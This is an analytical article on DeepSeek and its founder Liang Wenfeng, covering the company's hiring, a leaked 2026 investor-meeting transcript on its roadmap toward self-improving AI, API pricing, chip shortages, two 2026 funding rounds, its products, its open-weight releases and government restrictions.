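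Liang thought China had enough capital for innovation but lacked confidence and knew too little about organising talented people. He said money had never been the problem for DeepSeek, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His remark about money makes the company's early history sound easier than it was, since he had looked for outside investors in 2023 and found them wary of research.

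The export controls also gave Liang a practical reason to work on architecture, since a company that cannot buy enough chips has to get more out of the ones it has. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement, and less efficient use of data doubled it again.

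Whether DeepSeek's work was original in Liang's sense is disputed. Mu-ming Poo, a leading neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, considered R1 equal to the strongest model, but not a breakthrough "from 0 to 1" like the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. In an interview translated as CSET's *The Scientists Most Needed Today*, he called it progress "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed. He meant this as praise, and added that such progress may matter more than the original invention. Yet by his account DeepSeek was developing what others had invented, a role Liang wanted Chinese companies to leave behind.

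Poo is right about the scale of the achievement. DeepSeek improved mixture of experts but did not invent it, and OpenAI had released o1 before R1. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay on Springer Nature's community site, goes further and questions the *Nature* paper's claims of innovation and cost-efficiency.

But hardly any AI company's work would measure up to the Transformer, and Liang asked for something more modest. He called V2 "quite ordinary" by American standards and said it had surprised Silicon Valley because a Chinese company was contributing at all. DeepSeek did contribute. Latent attention was a new design, and DeepSeek could not simply have copied the method behind o1, because OpenAI had not published it. Others also learned from DeepSeek's work, including Andrew Carr, formerly of OpenAI, who used the training set-up from the V2 paper for his own models.

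### Who did the work

Liang told Yu in 2024 that the V2 team consisted mostly of new graduates, doctoral students near the end of their studies and people a few years out of university. None had returned from abroad. Latent attention began with a young researcher who had been studying how attention methods were evolving and decided to design an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months making it work.

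In 2023, Liang advised leaving people alone. Staff could use the GPUs without asking permission, but once an idea looked promising, management directed people and computing power to it.

Zegart and Johnston, writing for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, provide independent evidence on Liang's claims about hiring. They searched OpenAlex, a public database of research publications, for the 223 people credited as authors on five DeepSeek papers from January 2024 to February 2025, and found career histories for 201. Of these, 197 had at least one affiliation in China, and 111, or 55%, had never had one anywhere else. Forty-nine had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just a year.

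The study supports Liang's statement that China had plenty of suitable candidates, but not his claim that everyone on the V2 team was local. Zegart and Johnston also doubt that the researchers were inexperienced. The researchers had a median of 249 citations, compared with 338 for those credited in OpenAI's o1 report, and the 31 people who had worked on all five papers had a median of 501. However, citations are a poor measure of experience. A doctoral student can collect hundreds from one successful paper, and DeepSeek's own 2024 papers may have added to the totals.

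A more serious weakness in the data is that OpenAlex most likely merges some people who share a name. According to the study, Liang moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but Yu describes an entirely local career. The study also links DeepSeek's authors to a children's hospital in Boston and a fuel cell maker. Merging different people would add foreign affiliations and citations, making the staff look more international and more experienced than they were. The author lists also include people who labelled data or worked on business and compliance, so they cover more than the research team.

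In a June 2026 update, the Hoover Institution extended the analysis to seven papers and 356 authors. The share with careers only in China was almost unchanged, at 53.5%. Neither version can show that inexperienced people do better research, because neither compares DeepSeek with a similar laboratory that hired veterans.

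## Fame, outside money and products, 2025 to December 2026

### The users DeepSeek did not chase

R1 made DeepSeek famous around the world in early 2025. Many new users came to its chatbot around the Chinese New Year, at the end of January, although the company had hardly advertised. Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, had been paying to attract users. Li Na (李娜, 2026), in *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* ("Yang Zhilin's taste, Liang Wenfeng's restraint"), cites a person who had seen Moonshot's internal reviews as saying that its advertising bill at one point in late 2024 passed 100 million yuan a month, but that many of the people it attracted collected their sign-up points and never came back.

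Liang later said he had not spent money to keep DeepSeek's new users or tried to earn much from them. For a time the company did not even want to continue serving them, but they would not leave. He compared consumer traffic to sesame seeds and the larger prize ahead to a watermelon.

Revenue figures support his account. Osawa and Liu (2026) report in *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July* that DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. DeepSeek therefore made only about 50 million yuan (US$7 million) in 2025, the year of its greatest fame. But Liang said DeepSeek had little computing power that year, which also made restraint the easier choice.

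### The 2026 investor meeting

The fullest account of Liang's thinking in this period comes from a nearly four-hour online meeting with potential investors in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July and spread quickly on Chinese social media. According to *Low profile, high AI ambition* (Feng, 2026), DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript.

Two reports suggest that the transcript is broadly genuine. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), published on 18 June, a month before the leak, cites a source who said Liang had told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek cared only about making models more intelligent. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Liang was frustrated that his remarks had become public. Still, the text in circulation is rough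 and garbles some product names, so its general arguments are more reliable than any single number. Some writers confuse the meeting with the leak. For example, *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* ("Liang Wenfeng comes down the mountain: what is DeepSeek looking for?"; Zhang Jingwei 张经纬, 2026) dates the meeting to July.

According to the transcript, Liang told the investors that he had founded DeepSeek to pursue AGI, not to make as much money as possible or list the company on a stock exchange. He described the chatbot and the API, the paid service through which developers use the models, as by-products. DeepSeek had to build the models anyway, and a few people could run the service without salespeople or even customer support. He still expected income. He thought it quite possible that the API would bring in several hundred million dollars a year, and that about a billion would cover all the company's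 costs. But he thought anyone who had spent the previous three years drawing up business plans for AI would have wasted their time, because the technology changed too fast.

### From language models to robots

Liang described progress in AI as a staircase in which each step rests on the ones below. Language models came first. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, was the step of 2025. Agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, were the step of 2026. He expected continual learning next, then AI that improves itself, and finally robots.

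Liang explained continual learning by comparing a model with a new employee. After two months at a company, the employee understands a request such as "fetch Xiao Wang". A manager would have to tell a model who Xiao Wang is, what he does and where to find him. Liang thought models already outperformed people when they had complete instructions and background, but people bring decades of background to their work and nobody can write it all down. He admitted that no one had found a method that worked. At DeepSeek, he called the search a lottery that anyone could enter, because it took ideas more than GPUs.

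Liang thought a model that kept learning could do everything a person can do, including develop its own successor. When an investor asked what such an AI should do first, he said that until it had a body, he wanted AGI to help build the next version of the model. This is more specific than the "human-like" AI of the 2023 interview. But he gave no date for AGI when asked, though in 2024 he had spoken of two, five or ten years.

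People often call the point at which AI starts improving itself the singularity. Liang used the word but expected a long, continuous change with no threshold, which would speed up as better AI made AI research faster. DeepSeek was already acting on this idea. It wanted each new model to help DeepSeek's own researchers first, so it put coding agents ahead of agents for finance or medicine. Robots were the last step because Liang hoped self-improving AI would do most of the work of developing them.

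Liang's route to AGI left out video generation, 3D and world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. Working with images had been part of one of his three bets in 2024, but he now saw it as a component that consumer products needed but that could wait.

This plan leads to AI that designs its own successors, but the transcript contains nothing about keeping such AI under control. The biggest risk Liang named was that his staff might leave, and the investors did not ask about misuse or loss of control. DeepSeek's best-known published discussion of safety is still in the R1 paper. It covers harmful answers and people who strip the protections from public models, which are real problems but different from those that self-improvement would raise.

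### The ten-month pricing argument

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new equipment pays for itself in about ten months. He considered this a reasonable profit, given the risks and the money already spent on research.

If a server costs 1 million yuan and brings in 1 million every ten months, it brings in 6 million over five years, the working life Liang assumed for Nvidia's GPUs. This is the "six times" he mentioned. After paying for the server, DeepSeek would keep 5 million. Huawei's chips, which he expected to last three years at most, would bring in 3.6 times their cost. Both figures hold only if customers keep the machines busy and prices don't fall, and Liang expected the multiple to drop to four or three.

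Liang estimated that doubling DeepSeek's current prices would hardly reduce use and would nearly double revenue. Yet the company had cut the price of one model to a quarter of its previous level, and staff had cheered in the company chat. If he was right about demand, that cut gave up most of the model's revenue. He justified such restraint partly as strategy, arguing that a company that hopes to take 5% of the world's GDP through AI will lose to one that is content with 1%, which will lose in turn to one that wants 0.1%, until the share becomes too small to sustain a company.

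Open weights let competitors sell the same service, but Liang said these competitors could not run the models as cheaply. Suppose serving a request costs DeepSeek 1 yuan and it charges 6. A rival whose costs are 7 yuan cannot profitably undercut it. If DeepSeek charged 100 yuan, a rival with costs of 20 could easily take the business. Open weights therefore limit a company's profit, but Liang saw no conflict between releasing them and charging six times cost.

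The protection works only if rivals' costs are close to six times DeepSeek's. Liang said that Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were probably several times DeepSeek's, but if "several" means three, a rival could charge 5 yuan, undercut DeepSeek and still keep 2 yuan after costs.

In October 2026 DeepSeek narrowed the gap by publishing DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) say it is probably far more efficient for these models than the existing open tools. They expect other providers to adopt it quickly, which would lower prices or raise those providers' profits. They mention estimates that DeepSeek keeps up to 90% of its token revenue after the cost of serving. A price of six times cost would leave 83%, so the estimates are close to what Liang described. The release fits his remark in May that he wanted others to run DeepSeek's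 models well and worried only that they might fail, but it weakens his claim that they could not match DeepSeek's costs.

### Talent, data and chips

In 2024 Liang called originality the real gap between China and the United States, but in May 2026 he said the gap was resources. He saw almost no difference in talent, because chance largely determined which Chinese researchers went abroad and which stayed. He attributed any remaining difference to computing power, since researchers with fewer GPUs run fewer experiments and learn less.

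But Liang said that a lack of good training data also held China back, that Chinese companies had started producing it seriously only about six months earlier, and that more money would not speed up the work much. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data.

Liang put DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series GPUs, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two, so before the spring of 2026 it had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000. This is hard to reconcile with Dylan Patel's guess in 2024 that the company had more than 50,000. Part of the difference may be that Patel counted cards while Liang counted equivalents, since the weaker versions that Nvidia made for China would each count for less than one. Liang was also asking for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. But unless Patel's total consisted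 mostly of weaker cards, one of the two figures is badly wrong.

The shortage limits the size of DeepSeek's models. Liang estimated that the largest American models had about 800 billion active parameters, while the largest Chinese ones had tens of billions. He thought DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's new 950 chips to train a model as large as the American ones, not counting any earlier research. Huawei had offered DeepSeek 16,000, which he considered equal to about 4,000 recent Nvidia GPUs.

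Liang was more hopeful about software. Programmers have long depended on CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing GPU programs, but he thought AI coding tools and a simpler programming language called TileLang would let DeepSeek move its work to Huawei's chips. He expected production to be the remaining problem, probably for another three years. Zhang cites reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, on Huawei's 950 chips in 2027. In May Liang had said Huawei's allocation was enough for the current generation but not the next, so the plan would require many more chips or a more modest model.

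### Two funding rounds

In 2023 Liang had found investors wary of research because they needed to sell their stakes before long. When DeepSeek first took outside money, in June 2026, the terms addressed this problem. Investors put money into a partnership that Liang manages, not into DeepSeek itself. They received no votes and could not sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The article is a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information that Reuters could not verify. The one exception was China's national AI fund, which invested directly and received votes, with no lock-up.

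Jiang reports that Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money. Jiang's source put the company's value after the round at about 400 billion yuan. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) gives more than 350 billion, based on better evidence, a stock-exchange filing by a luggage maker whose subsidiary had invested indirectly.

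A second funding round was under way when the transcript leaked. Stanciuc, again citing Bloomberg, writes that Liang told prospective investors in July to hold off. But by early September the round was almost complete at 50 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *新股消息* (2026), and DeepSeek then doubled its size. DoNews (2026), citing The Information in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, reports that DeepSeek did so because the price of Nvidia's best chips was rising and it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom collapsed.

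| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | more than 350 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | about 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Battery maker CATL and affiliates | about 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |
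| Votes for investors | only the national AI fund | none |

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had not disclosed the size of the second round by 20 November. The partnership for the 31 new investors holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to company records cited in Guo Wenqing's (郭文青, 2026) *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Dividing 105.5 billion by 615.5 billion gives 17.1%, so the two reported figures fit that stake, but the records do not show what any investor paid.

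The second round is harder to explain, because Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek was not short of money and that spending even 20 billion yuan on chips in 2026 would be a major achievement for its purchasing staff. Rising chip prices explain part of the change. DeepSeek is also building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

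DeepSeek may next raise money from the public. Guo cites the newspaper National Business Daily as confirming that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's technology exchange. Investors without votes cannot force Liang to put profit first, but a listed company has to publish its results, and its share price reacts to them.

Those results are still modest. In July, Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million* that the company was earning revenue at a rate of about US$42 million a month. Osawa and Liu later gave a total of US$70.7 million for January to July, which is less than two months at that rate, so the annualized figure must be based on a very recent peak. DeepSeek was still making a net loss.

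### Keeping the team

Liang told investors that DeepSeek's only core interest was a stable team. He said that if nobody left, the company would certainly achieve AGI, and setbacks would only delay it. This was a bold claim, because DeepSeek had no working method for the next step on its roadmap. Liang expected the first funding round to help keep the team together because it gave employees valuable stock options, and he said DeepSeek had always lost fewer people than its competitors.

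By September, rivals including ByteDance and Xiaomi had hired away some of DeepSeek's researchers, according to 金融界, which calls this a loss of core talent. The same report says DeepSeek had about 300 employees and was looking for 150 more. Nobody has published a count of the departures, so they can't be compared with the industry norm.

Growth was also changing the loose management that Liang had praised in 2023. In May 2026 he still wanted assigned work to fill no more than half of anyone's time, leaving the rest for research they chose themselves, and he said people rarely worked overtime. But he told investors that some departments now needed a proper hierarchy, because much of the work could not move forward without one.

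### Products as by-products, or as competition

DeepSeek released the final version of V4-Pro, the larger model of its V4 series, on 13 August 2026. Zhang writes that the company raised API prices overall and began charging more at busy times than at quiet ones. This encourages customers to move work that can wait to quiet times, when GPUs would otherwise be idle, which makes sense for a company short of chips. If Liang's view of demand is right, raising prices would also increase revenue. In November DeepSeek also began charging for web search and page retrieval.

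On the same day as V4-Pro, DeepSeek published Harness, a program that lets a model act as an agent. Users can add plug-ins to it. In October DeepSeek combined the Harness team with the teams for its website, app and developer platform in a new product department. Its head is Cui Tianyi, who joined DeepSeek in March after almost nine years at the trading firm Jane Street. Li Na reports that by 4 November Harness had 1.54 million daily users and about 35,000 plug-ins from outside developers. The team was planning a plug-in market and had begun posting videos for ordinary users.

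DeepSeek also invested in robotics. It bought about 141 million yuan of shares when the robot maker Unitree went public, according to 金融界. Zhang cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek led a funding round of tens of millions of dollars for Winverse AI, which develops world models and "brains" for robots. Liang had put robots last on his roadmap and left world models off it. But he had also said he was glad for others to work on such things, and buying a stake takes far fewer of DeepSeek's people than starting a project would.

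In *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth*, Li Penghui (2026) summarises the company's position in May, which was that products follow from AGI research. Harness partly fits this description, since agents are a step on Liang's roadmap and a good coding agent helps DeepSeek's own researchers. Li Na expects product work and basic research to conflict because they need the same limited supply of engineers.

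By November her reading had become the more convincing. A plug-in market and a following on a video site do little for research, and more than a million daily users need reliable service and someone to answer their complaints. Liang's statement that a few people could manage the products was plausible in May, before the department existed. But there is no sign yet that research has slowed, and DeepSeek kept releasing new models through October.

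### Open weights and DeepSeek's standing

Liang told investors in May that even DeepSeek's strongest models would probably remain open, and that it would not keep better versions for itself. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) also reports this as likely rather than promised. In October DeepSeek published the weights of V4.1-Flash-1017 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use or change the model with almost no conditions. The model has 552 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and accepts images, as Liang had said later versions of V4 would.

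DeepSeek no longer leads the open models in overall ability. When Brand and Lambert wrote on 20 October, a Xiaomi model topped the ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the same company's Progress Index, as Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The best closed American models were still some months ahead. DeepSeek's strength was value for money. Brand and Lambert found that V4.1-Flash-1017 dominated on performance relative to price in DeepSWE, a test of programming agents.

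Governments may now decide how widely DeepSeek's models spread. In October the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order that bars DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert consider it unclear whether the order also covers models that other companies have adapted from DeepSeek's or trained on its output, as Nvidia has done. A broad reading would give American companies a reason to avoid DeepSeek's weights even when they are free. The order does not stop private users from downloading them.

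China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. The draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology, and Brand and Lambert think the first reactions to it were exaggerated. But if the draft becomes law and the government later narrows that exception, Liang could no longer decide alone whether DeepSeek's strongest models stay open to the world.
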